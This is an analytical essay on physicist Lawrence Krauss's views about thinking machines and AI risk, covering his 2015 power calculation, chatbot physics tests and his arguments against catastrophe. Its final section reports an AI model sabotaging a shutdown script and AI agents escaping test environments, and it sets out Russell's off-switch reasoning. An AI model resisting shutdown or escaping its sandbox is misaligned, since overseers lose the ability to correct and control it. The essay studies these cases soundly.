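# Lawrence Krauss on machine minds and the risks of AI

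## Krauss's background and his view that machines could one day think

Lawrence Krauss (born 1954) is a Canadian-American theoretical physicist and cosmologist who writes popular books on physics and has commented on artificial intelligence since at least 2015. He thinks that conscious machines are possible in principle and that fears of an AI catastrophe are exaggerated. In 1995 he argued that empty space holds most of the energy in the universe. Two teams of astronomers found evidence for this in 1998, and their discovery won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics. His book *A Universe from Nothing* (2012) became a bestseller. He taught at Yale, Case Western Reserve and Arizona State University, where in 2008 he founded the Origins Project, a programme on questions such as how the universe and life began.

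From 2006 to 2018, according to his biography in the review Inference, Krauss chaired the Board of Sponsors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a publication best known for its warnings about nuclear war. After finding that he had violated its policy against sexual harassment, Arizona State did not renew his directorship of the Origins Project in 2018. Krauss had called the press report of the allegations slanderous. He retired from the university in 2019 and now heads a separate non-profit, the Origins Project Foundation, which produces *The Origins Podcast with Lawrence Krauss*. He also writes a newsletter, Critical Mass. AI is not his research field, and he has commented on it only in a handful of short essays, interviews and podcast episodes.

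A *large language model* is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on such models. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would be a machine able to do all the intellectual work that people can do. *Machine consciousness* means subjective experience or self-awareness in a machine. A program might be skilled at a task, such as writing proofs, and still experience nothing. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or another catastrophe from which humanity could not recover.

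### The 2015 essay

In 2015 the website Edge asked a large group of scientists and writers its annual question, "What do you think about machines that think?" In *What, Me Worry?*, Krauss (2015) answered that he did not share most of the current worries and was excited by the prospect of thinking machines, partly for what they would reveal about consciousness. Apart from logistics, he could imagine "no other impediment in principle" to a truly self-aware machine.

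He offered no argument for this, but it fits an assumption he had worked with for years, that consciousness has a physical, computational basis. In 1999 Krauss and Starkman relied on it in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, where they concluded that life could not last forever in an expanding universe because no finite system can carry out infinitely many computations. They allowed that the assumption might be wrong, though they found it hard to imagine a physical basis for consciousness that would escape the limits they described. In an undated Big Think video, *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Fear a Robot Apocalypse*, Krauss likewise saw no obstacle to computers becoming conscious "in some sense" and added that the highest forms of consciousness on Earth may one day not be purely biological.

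As a physicist, Krauss is most interested in how such machines would do physics. He wrote in 2015 that machines already do most of the calculating in science, and that graduate students leave their algebra to the program Mathematica. He asked what a machine would study if it chose the questions as well as the answers, and whether it would do physics the way people do. He guessed that quantum computers, if they ever became practical, would have a better intuition for quantum phenomena than any human, and he wondered when the first machine would win a Nobel Prize.

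Krauss placed all of this well in the future. He wrote that thinking computers would need a digital architecture that "bears little resemblance to current computers" and that they were unlikely to rival consciousness in the near term. He based both claims on a short calculation about electrical power.

### The power calculation

The calculation has three inputs. A computer with the storage and processing capacity of the human mind, built with the technology of the day, would use more than 10 terawatts (10^13 watts), which Krauss put within a factor of two of humanity's total power consumption. The brain uses about 10 watts. The number of operations that computers perform per watt had been doubling about every three years.

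Dividing 10^13 watts by 10 watts gives a factor of 10^12. Forty doublings would close that gap, since 2^40 is about 1.1 × 10^12. At three years per doubling, this would take 120 years, until about 2135. Krauss added that each doubling needs a fairly radical change in technology, and that forty of them were extremely unlikely unless the way computers compute changed fundamentally.

Textbooks usually put the brain's power use at about 20 watts, which would remove only one of the forty doublings. The result depends almost entirely on the 10-terawatt figure, and Krauss did not say where it comes from.

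According to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025), the most efficient supercomputer of late 2013 performed 4.5 billion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) per watt. At that rate, 10 terawatts would have powered about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Krauss was therefore in effect assuming that the brain's work is equivalent to roughly that many FLOP/s, or fewer if he had less efficient machines in mind.

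Published estimates of the brain's computing requirements differ enormously, mainly because researchers have set out to estimate different things. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) how much computation would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Another starts with a part of the brain whose function machines can already approximate, such as the visual cortex, and scales up the computation those machines use to the whole brain. A third sets an upper limit based on the brain's energy use and the minimum energy that computing physically requires. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that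 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. He also warned that these were rough estimates and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on them.

For copying a brain, the standard estimate is 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the copy must include. This range comes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still cites it. The computing power implied by Krauss's 10 terawatts is near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. It is 45 times the level that Carlsmith thought unlikely to be needed, and 45 million times his central figure.

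Storage, which Krauss also mentioned, does not rescue the 10 terawatts at the low end. Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure is 5 × 10^15 bits, or about 0.6 petabytes. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) gives 950 watts per petabyte for idle hard disks in 2016, so that much data would have needed about 600 watts. (A running simulation would need faster and hungrier memory.)

Changing only the 10-terawatt figure in Krauss's calculation cuts his estimate from 120 years to about 43. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would have drawn about 220 kilowatts on the best supercomputer of 2013. That is 22,000 times the power of a 10-watt brain, a gap that would take between 14 and 15 doublings to close.

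Chips have improved a good deal since then. *To Store or To Regenerate?* puts NVIDIA's B200, a 2024 AI chip, at 0.44 joules per trillion operations, so 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 440 watts. The table applies that efficiency to each estimate.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Power at B200 efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range Carlsmith found plausible | 10^13 | 4.4 watts |
| More likely than not enough (Carlsmith) | 10^15 | 440 watts |
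| High end of the plausible range (Carlsmith) | 10^17 | 44 kilowatts |
| Under 10% chance that more is needed (Carlsmith) | 10^21 | 440 megawatts |
| Implied by Krauss's 10 terawatts | 4.5 × 10^22 | 20 gigawatts |
| Most detailed copy of a brain (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^30 | 440,000 terawatts |

These figures cover only the chip, not cooling or networking. They also assume 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise and less demanding than the 64-bit arithmetic used in supercomputer rankings, so part of the apparent gain since 2013 comes from the change in precision.

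In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, then the largest operating AI data center, had 946 megawatts of computing power capacity, about a ten-thousandth of Krauss's 10 terawatts. Yet if all of it fed chips as efficient as the B200, it would support about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, twice the level that Carlsmith thought unlikely to be needed. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity for a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024.

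### Doubling times and the limits of silicon

Krauss's three-year doubling time has held up much better than his 10-terawatt figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the energy efficiency of the graphics processors (GPUs) used in machine learning doubled every 3.0 years. Epoch AI's later *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the doubling time at two years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and Flamm, 2026) found that 16-bit performance doubles every 1.43 years while power draw doubles only every 15 years, which implies that efficiency doubles about every 1.6 years. Supercomputers have improved more slowly, with the best efficiency rising from 4.5 to 65.39 billion FLOP/s per watt between late 2013 and 2023, a doubling roughly every two and a half years.

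AI chips' gains in energy efficiency may be slowing too. *To Store or To Regenerate?* reports that the energy per operation fell elevenfold from NVIDIA's P100 in 2016 to its A100 in 2020, but only threefold from the A100 to the B200 in 2024. In the second period, efficiency doubled about every 2.6 years, which is close to Krauss's figure. Even if it doubled every two years, his 120 years would fall only to 80.

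His remark that each doubling takes a fairly radical change in technology looks too strong. Efficiency doubled five times in the eight years from the P100 to the B200, all on ordinary silicon. His case is better over the longer run. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an estimated ceiling for conventional chips of about 3 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16-bit precision. The B200 is only about seven doublings below that, give or take two or three, so forty doublings are out of the question for chips of the present kind. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of hardware modelled on the nervous system, also concludes that further progress will need fundamentally new devices and materials.

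Forty may not be necessary. At that ceiling, 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 3 watts, less than a brain uses. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, ordinary chips could match the brain's power budget without a new architecture. The workload implied by Krauss's 10 terawatts would still take about 150 megawatts at the same ceiling, so his conclusion about architecture depends on the 10-terawatt figure.

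Krauss's reasoning also has a gap that no measurement can fill. The 120 years is the time until a machine can think on 10 watts, but a thinking machine doesn't have to be that efficient, as long as someone can power it. Even on Krauss's own premises, a machine that starts at 10 terawatts could be powered by a site the size of Colossus 2 after about 13 doublings in efficiency, or 40 years.

### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

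The calculation is relevant to copying a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an *emulation* if it reproduces the brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail, and a *simulation* if it only matches the outputs. Krauss did not make this distinction. Under the most demanding estimates in the table, the power required is absurdly large and his pessimism is justified.

For the simplest emulations, it is already out of date. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified emulation on the scale of the human brain would need a large cluster, but no larger than xAI's first Colossus, which had 100,000 chips. One team has already run a human-scale model on 14,000 GPUs. These models leave out a great deal, and nobody knows which omissions matter. They lack, for example, the chemical signals that modulate neurons and the long-term changes in synapses, so they could not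 form new memories.

On their account, memory and the links between chips limit emulation at mammalian scale more than energy per operation does. Peak processing speed has been growing about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links. Data are even scarcer, since no method has yet recorded every spike of every neuron in any animal's whole brain. Krauss's hunch about architecture gets some support from hardware that computes only when a neuron fires, which could cut the work by orders of magnitude. Intel's Hala Point system works this way and already holds over 1.15 billion artificial neurons.

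Krauss's calculation shows very little about matching the brain's *abilities*. Carlsmith points out that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. He also says that enough hardware does not by itself produce a capable machine, because someone still has to create the software, and training it takes far more computation than running it. One image classifier used about 10^10 operations to label a picture and about 10^19 in training. Krauss's estimate omits both the possible shortcuts and the training, so it could be too high or too low.

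The power comparison shows even less about consciousness, which Krauss set out to discuss. If consciousness depends on the brain's internal workings, the relevant figure is the power needed to emulate a brain, but a machine could need far less if the right pattern of inputs and outputs is enough. Krauss did not choose between these views, and measuring power use cannot determine which is right.

### The 2025 paper on incompleteness

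Ten years later Krauss co-authored a paper that is in some tension with the essay. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that no set of computable rules can be a complete theory of physics, and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation.

Faizal and colleagues start from a theory of quantum gravity written as a formal system, a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any such system, if it is consistent and rich enough to express arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable and cannot prove its own consistency. Faizal and colleagues add Alfred Tarski's theorem that the system cannot define truth for its own statements, and Gregory Chaitin's that it cannot settle statements above a certain complexity. They infer that no calculation can determine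 some physical facts, perhaps including the exact microscopic states of black holes. To reach those facts, they add an outside "truth predicate" to the theory, which marks statements as true although no algorithm could generate the full list. They call what it supplies "non-algorithmic understanding" and hold that nature itself contains it.

The paper relies on an argument about human minds by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classes this argument as a direct challenge to the view that computation can be enough for consciousness. According to the argument, a formal system cannot prove its own consistency, but an insightful mathematician can often see that it is consistent. A computer is bound by its formal system, so the mathematician can do something that the computer cannot. Faizal and colleagues write that this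 argument "shows" that non-algorithmic understanding reaches truths beyond formal proof, and in their acknowledgments they call it the basis of their approach. They attribute the bluntest claim, that "human mathematicians can apprehend Gödelian truths, whereas computers cannot", to Penrose and his allies, who trace the ability to quantum effects in the brain.

The weak step in Lucas and Penrose's argument is the claim that a mathematician can "see" that the unprovable statement is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician must know that the system is consistent, and people have no infallible way of knowing this for complicated systems. They trust the axioms, or they prove consistency from stronger ones, which a computer can also do.

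The step from logic to physics has also drawn objections. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, separates what a system can prove from what it can run. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. A computer can still run the game easily, because the next step never depends on the answer. Showing that the universe cannot be simulated would require evidence that nature solves uncomputable problems to move from one moment to the next, and no one has such evidence. Kreinovich (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relatesto Physics*, had made the related point on a mailing list for logicians that a theory of everything has to predict particular events, while the theorem restricts general statements about all numbers or all cases.

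Faizal, Krauss, Shabir and Marino also define a truth predicate as something beyond computation, then place it in nature by analogy with the geometry of general relativity. Physicists accepted that geometry because it predicted measurements. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026), a post on the blog Against Professional Philosophy, objects that with this move "we cease doing physics". Khan (2026), whom the four thanked in their acknowledgments, defends the paper as important in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*. On balance, the objections look decisive against the claim about simulation, and the argument about minds is no stronger.

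Strictly speaking, the paper is compatible with the essay. A machine could be self-aware and still miss some mathematical truths, and if human insight did rest on quantum effects, engineers might one day build a device that used them. But in 2015 Krauss expected a new *digital* architecture, and any digital computer follows an algorithm. If people grasp truths that no algorithm can reach, there is an obstacle in principle to such a machine matching a human mind, and Krauss mentions no such obstacle in the essay. It is also unclear whether he has changed his view of machines. He is one of the paper's four authors, and his own statement in UBC Okanagan News' *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* (2025) concerns the laws of physics, not minds. Still, the paper implies an answer to one of his questions from 2015. If Lucas and Penrose were right, a digital computer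 would not do physics the way people do, because people could grasp some truths that it could not.

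## What Krauss says chatbots can do, and the tests of ChatGPT on physics

Krauss thinks machines could one day be conscious, but he has a low opinion of the ones people use now. He explained this most fully in a summer 2025 interview with Andrew Chapados for Blaze News, *'Neither artificial nor intelligent'*. He said that "AI is neither artificial nor intelligent at this point," that AGI is still a long way off, and that chatbots "beautifully regurgitate" what is online. He said this was partly why he worries about AI less than some people do.

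Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, had already used the slogan in *Atlas of AI* (2021) to argue that AI depends on minerals, energy and human labour. Krauss did not explain the "artificial" half. He may have meant that chatbots draw on human writing.

Chapados also reported that Krauss does not regard chatbots as a *sentient* intelligence, meaning one that can feel. Physics problems can test only the separate claim about intelligence.

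There is no known published record of Krauss himself testing ChatGPT on physics in 2023. The evidence from that year comes from other physicists and from journalists.

### Why a right answer can prove little

Krauss did not spell out his argument, but it has a strong version. Developers train large language models on much of the text online, including physics textbooks, worked problems and exam solutions. When a chatbot answers a standard question correctly, it may have worked the answer out or reproduced something close to a passage from its training, and the answer reads equally well either way. People who can clearly explain why the Moon doesn't fall to Earth can usually solve a related problem, so listeners are used to treating fluency as a sign of understanding. A program trained on thousands of such explanations can produce a clear one without being able to solve the related problem.

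*Understanding* here means grasping a subject well enough to reason correctly about new cases. A right answer to a familiar question is weak evidence of it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system that understands mechanics gets a textbook question right 95% of the time, and a system that only stores text gets it right 90% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then sees a right answer, should raise the probability of understanding from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If the question is new and the second system's rate falls to 5%, a right answer raises the probability to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05), or 95%.

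The argument supports only the conclusion that right answers to familiar questions are weak evidence of understanding. Krauss makes a much stronger claim, that AI is not intelligent. To support it, he would need to show that the systems fail on new problems, and he offered no such evidence in the interview.

### What physicists found in 2023

OPB's *We asked the new AI to do some simple rocket science* (2023) recounts that staff at the American broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT for the rocket equation in February 2023. The equation, Δv = v_e ln(m₀/m₁), gives a rocket's gain in speed from its exhaust speed and its mass before and after burning fuel. ChatGPT produced authoritative-sounding text with several errors and the wrong equation. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni told NPR that the program was "mimicking a bunch of physics textbooks".

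The word "regurgitate" fits this failure badly, even though the failure looks like support for Krauss. ChatGPT failed to recall the rocket equation, which is in so many textbooks that a program that simply repeated them would have got it right. Luccioni described such programs as making new combinations of words from what they have learned.

A month later the physicist Sidney Perkowitz tried the program for Physics World. He found no misinterpreted concepts in its short physics essays and would have rated them as more than acceptable from undergraduates. When he typed in two false equations, "F=mv" and "R=VI", ChatGPT identified them as wrong versions of Newton's and Ohm's laws and supplied the right ones. It also identified E=mc² correctly, but then wrongly stated that a small amount of energy can be converted into a large mass.

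That mistake is a much better example for Krauss. Because c² is about 9 × 10^16 in standard units, one gram of matter corresponds to 9 × 10^13 joules, roughly the energy released by the Nagasaki bomb. Anyone who understands the equation knows that a small amount of mass corresponds to a large amount of energy. ChatGPT gave the formula and the usual sentence about it, but swapped "mass" and "energy" in the sentence.

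GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. According to Nautilus' *What Does ChatGPT Know About Science?*, it got the direction right every time, even when the tester entered the equation repeatedly, and gave a far deeper answer on combining general relativity with quantum mechanics. In keeping with Krauss's views, the article also warns that a model that answers 2+2 correctly may only be recognising a common sequence.

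Two physicists ran more systematic tests. Colin West of the University of Colorado Boulder used the Force Concept Inventory, a 30-question multiple-choice test of basic Newtonian mechanics. Its wrong options match common misconceptions, such as the idea that a moving object needs a constant push. *Will AI chatbots replace physicists?* (Dacey, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 28, whereas random guessing among the five options would score about 6. Dacey opened the article with an imaginary physicist who grants that chatbots are good at regurgitating text but thinks it will be ages before they can handle physical concepts. He called this view "almost certainly misguided". Krauss expressed a very similar view two years later.

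West's result cannot show which explanation is right, because GPT-4 would be expected to score high under either one. Teachers have used the Force Concept Inventory since 1992, and OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on many discussions of the test's questions.

Gerd Kortemeyer, now at ETH Zurich, ran a broader test, giving GPT-3.5 the actual homework and exams from a calculus-based introductory physics course. Optics and Photonics News' *Teaching Physics in the Age of GPT* reports that it would have barely passed. Kortemeyer wrote in his paper that it made many of the errors of a beginning student. Those errors are hard to interpret, because the model could have picked them up from the many beginners' mistakes on the internet.

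The bare pass Kortemeyer reported and the near-perfect score West reported are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and different kinds of questions. Neither result is strong evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would do.

### Separating recall from reasoning

The obvious remedy is to ask a question that cannot have been in the model's training data, for example by changing the physics in a standard problem. For a planet in a circular orbit, gravity supplies the acceleration v²/r. If gravity weakens with the square of distance, then v²/r = k/r², where k is a constant. The time for one orbit is T = 2πr/v, so T² is proportional to r³. This is Kepler's third law, which appears many times in every model's training data. If gravity weakened with the *cube* of distance instead, v²/r would equal k/r³ and T² would be proportional to r⁴, but a model that only repeats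 the familiar law will answer r³.

This variation could still have been in the model's training text, so a careful examiner also asks whether such an orbit would last. It would not, because the slightest push inward or outward would send the planet drifting steadily towards the star or away from it. Each extra step makes it less likely that the training text contained the whole chain of answers.

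Examiners can also change the numbers or wording of a question, or write new problems after the model's training has ended. A much higher score on the familiar questions than on the new ones suggests that the model is relying on recall. A single wrong answer does not, since people who understand a subject also make mistakes.

In July 2025, the summer of Krauss's interview, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind passed a demanding test of this kind. Each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The organisers choose new problems every year, and the solutions are full written proofs. "Regurgitate" was already a poor description of the best systems, though Krauss was talking about chatbots, and neither company had released its experimental model.

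Unsolved problems are the strictest test, provided they really are unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that the model had found existing papers he had not known about. The literature search was useful, but Krauss's suspicion would have been correct in this case.

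### The podcasts with Sabine Hossenfelder

Krauss has discussed newer systems with Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist with a large YouTube following. The two began hosting a podcast series, *What's New in Science*, in early 2025. In his notes on the episodes, Krauss mostly names the topics and only sometimes gives an opinion.

On 14 March 2025 they talked about a new "Google AI scientist", presumably the AI co-scientist that Google had announced the month before. That system uses several copies of Google's Gemini model to generate, check and rank research hypotheses. Krauss's notes contain no verdict on it.

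In the episode of 7 July 2025, Krauss discussed what he described as a new claim by DeepMind that AI systems could design and test new coding algorithms, which might then help train future systems. He thought it sounded like science fiction but noted that it could reduce the energy needed to build and train language models. His description fits AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind had announced in May. In that system, a language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

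This design complicates the argument about regurgitation. Even if the language model only recombines code from its training, the tests remove the combinations that don't work, and after many rounds the survivors can be better than anything in the training text. The system as a whole would then produce something new, although no single proposal from the model required much insight. Krauss's remark about chatbots, made around the same time, does not cover systems like this one.

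In the notes for 13 February 2026, Krauss came closest to saying how he would test the claims himself. He and Hossenfelder had gone through a recent "swirl of claims" about machines proving famous open problems, asking what was hype, what was rediscovery and what might really be changing in how mathematicians search for results. "Rediscovery" is a more precise version of the regurgitation argument, and a better one because it can be checked case by case. Krauss also allowed that some of the claims might be neither hype nor rediscovery.

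Krauss's latest known comment on AI is from 24 April 2026. In *What's New in Science With Sabine and Lawrence*, Krauss (2026) described the case of Sid Sijbrandij of the software company GitLab, who had an inoperable cancer of the spine. According to Krauss, Sijbrandij paid for extensive diagnostics, AI data mining and a group of scientists who developed vaccines matched to his genes, and he had been free of cancer for a year. Krauss took this as a sign of the "potential power" of combining AI with genetic medicine. Sijbrandij is only one patient and had many treatments at once, so his case cannot show how much the AI contributed. In the same notes, Krauss called heat generation in computers perhaps the biggest problem in AI now, which recalls his 2015 power calculation.

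Krauss's tone is warmer in 2026, but he has not withdrawn his 2025 remarks, and his praise of AI as a tool for searching medical data is consistent with them.

### Proofs of open problems

A machine proof of a well-known open conjecture is stronger evidence against Krauss than a solved olympiad problem, because the people who set olympiad problems already know the solutions. The evidence is stronger still if the proof comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, since text that only sounds like a proof would fail the check.

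Such a proof cannot be repetition, because there is no earlier one to repeat. Krauss's worry about rediscovery also applies less here. A forgotten paper might well contain the answer to a minor Erdős problem, but specialists are very unlikely to have overlooked a proof of a conjecture that many of them were working on.

Mathematicians often build new proofs by recombining known techniques. A defender of Krauss could say that a model does only this when it produces a new proof, but if that counts as "regurgitating," the word no longer distinguishes chatbots from people or gives a reason to call chatbots unintelligent.

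Krauss's paper on undecidability, written with Faizal and colleagues, doesn't supply a deeper reason for doubt either. It draws on the argument that people can grasp truths no algorithm can reach. That argument is about statements a formal system *cannot* prove, so it doesn't apply to theorems with Lean proofs, which a formal system can prove. In principle, a computer could find every such proof by listing all possible proofs in order of length, although this would take absurdly long. *Reply to "Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything"* also says the paper's claim is about "reality itself" and not about human understanding.

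Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof. Physicists also have to decide which approximations are safe and whether a theory matches measurements. Developers have started to try open problems in physics too. A former physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons described some unsolved problems in a post. People at Anthropic chose one to work on and later paid the blogger to write about it for the company's science blog. The blogger signed no agreement with Anthropic and kept control of the conclusions. But because Anthropic chose from the list, it could have taken the problem that best suited its model, so a success would be weaker evidence against Krauss than if the blogger had made the choice.

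These tests don't settle Krauss's other claim, that AGI is a long way off. Physics exams and olympiad problems cover only a small part of human intellectual work, and a system could do well on them and still fail at tasks that most people find easy.

Krauss never said how long "a long way" is, so no single result can refute him. But in about two years, models went from barely passing an introductory physics course to earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the distance looks shorter than it did in 2023.

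## Why Krauss doubts that AI threatens human survival

Krauss doubts that AI threatens human survival partly because he believes AGI is a long way off. He also argues that people keep control of the machines they build, that they can stop using a machine that does more harm than good, and that thinking machines would probably have empathy. These other three arguments do not depend on AGI being far off.

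Krauss made these arguments in 2015, in the Edge essay and the Big Think video. The blog post *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking likely wrong to fear advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) quoted the video in June, so it was out by then. In the video, Krauss mentions that someone had just written to him about his elevator example, so he probably recorded it after the Edge essay came out in January.

Krauss disagreed with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk about the danger of AI. According to Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015), Hawking thought that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" because machines could redesign themselves much faster than biological evolution works. Musk compared research in the area to summoning a demon. In the Big Think video, Krauss called both men friends and said he understood their concerns,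 but was less worried "in the near term at the very least". Like Hawking, he had no doubt that thinking machines could evolve faster than humans, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad.

### Control through "initial algorithms"

Krauss's favourite example of a machine that already makes decisions for people is the elevator, a rudimentary computer that determines how and when they get to their apartments. Autopilots also guide airliners, and cars alert their owners when a service is due. Krauss wrote that people have not lost control by delegating such decisions, "because we create the conditions and initial algorithms that determine the decision-making".

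An elevator engineer writes rules that cover every combination of floor, door position and pressed button and, before anyone gets in, can check that the doors will never open between floors.

To build a large language model, developers choose the training text, write the training procedure and pick a score for the procedure to improve. The procedure then adjusts billions of numbers in small steps. The model's behaviour depends on those numbers, which no programmer wrote. City Journal's *Something Like Fire* quotes the AI scientist Sam Bowman, who said that anyone who looks inside ChatGPT sees "millions of numbers flipping around" and has no idea what they mean. Researchers have since learned to interpret some of them, but nobody can check a model's behaviour in every situation the way an engineer can check an elevator's. Developers create the initial algorithm, as Krauss said, but it determines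 much less about a language model's behaviour than about an elevator's.

A defender of Krauss could reply that people control many things they don't understand. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Econlib quotes, compared AI to domesticated animals, which people also design to serve their own interests. Breeders turned wolves into dogs without knowing genetics, by keeping the animals that behaved well. Developers do something similar when they test a model and retrain it if they dislike the results.

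This is a good reply for behaviour that can be observed. But selecting on test results will keep a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use. Control also depends on the "conditions" in Krauss's sentence, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of their test environments and broke into other systems.

### Ending the partnership

Krauss compared an intelligent machine to a helpful partner. He wrote that any partnership involves some trust and some loss of control, and that people keep it going if the benefits outweigh the losses, but "if they don't, we sever it." He saw no difference between a human partner and a machine.

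For this to work, people have to notice the losses in time and be able to stop. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had an automatic system that could push the nose down when a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the plane was pitched up too steeply. One of the planes crashed in October 2018, and airlines kept flying the rest. After a second crash in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the system. Krauss could fairly say that people ended the partnership when the harm became clear. But that took two crashes and 346 deaths, and people can't learn from a first accident if it kills everyone.

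By saying "we," he also overlooks competition between companies. A company that gives up a harmful but profitable system may lose business to competitors that keep theirs, so each company may carry on even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raises a more basic difficulty in *Human Compatible* (2019). A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee. Suppose it scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and someone will switch it off on the way with probability p. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 1 − p. If disabling the switch lowers its score by c, it can score 1 − c by doing so. A robot that maximises its expected score will disable the switch whenever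 c is smaller than p, even if it has no fear of death.

There is some evidence of this in real systems. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial, and the model may only have been trying to finish the maths problems it had been given. That would still fit Russell's argument that an ordinary task is enough to make a machine resist being switched off.

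The best reply on Krauss's behalf comes from Russell himself. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, considers a robot that is uncertain how much value, u, its user would place on some action. The robot can act at once, which is worth the average of u, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. A user who knows what they want will allow the action if u is positive and switch the robot off if u is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(u, 0).

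Suppose u, the value of the robot's action to the user, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the user blocks the action when u is negative. A robot like this does better by leaving its off switch alone, so it is possible in principle to build the partner Krauss had in mind.

The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the user's judgment. If the robot is sure that u is 10, waiting gains it nothing. If the user also switches it off by mistake a tenth of the time, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot again has a reason to get around the switch. Nobody yet knows how to verify that a trained model has the right kind of uncertainty. Krauss assumed that people could end the partnership, but with a capable machine, engineers would have to make that possible.

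### Would a thinking machine have empathy?

In the Big Think video, Krauss complained that people always present computers as incapable of empathy or emotion. He expected any intelligent machine to learn from its experience "like a biological conscious being", and found it hard to believe that it would not develop many human characteristics.

Experience alone probably wouldn't give a machine empathy. People learn empathy partly from experience, but they start with brains that evolved in social animals whose young needed years of care. Some psychopaths learn quickly and read other people's feelings well, yet care little about them. Human characteristics also include cruelty and ambition, and Krauss gave no reason why a machine would pick up only the good ones.

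The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where his *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Better planning helps an agent reach its goal but doesn't give it a reason to adopt a kinder one, just as a chess program still plays to win as it gets stronger.

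The thesis is only that a brilliant and callous machine is *possible*, whereas Krauss was talking about what he found likely. Developers also train models on human writing, which is full of people caring about each other, and then train them further to be considerate, so the models' goals aren't chosen at random. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued similarly in *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* (2023). He accepted that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but thought that such a mismatch between intelligence and goals was rare unless someone had worked to produce it.

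This makes Krauss's view more plausible than it was in 2015, when few people expected advanced AI to come from training on internet text. But it's still only a hope, because a model that has learned to describe kindness accurately from all that text may not act kindly if it has real power.

Even a machine with human characteristics, including real empathy, might treat people the way people treat farmed chickens. In a 2015 question session, recorded in Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, Hawking said that the danger was competence, not malice. People who build a hydroelectric dam have empathy and don't hate ants, but they will flood an anthill that is in the way. Krauss knows how limited human empathy can be. In his notes for a 2023 podcast with the philosopher Peter Singer, included in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Origins Podcast with Lawrence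 Krauss*, he called the suffering of animals in industrial food production "disgusting".

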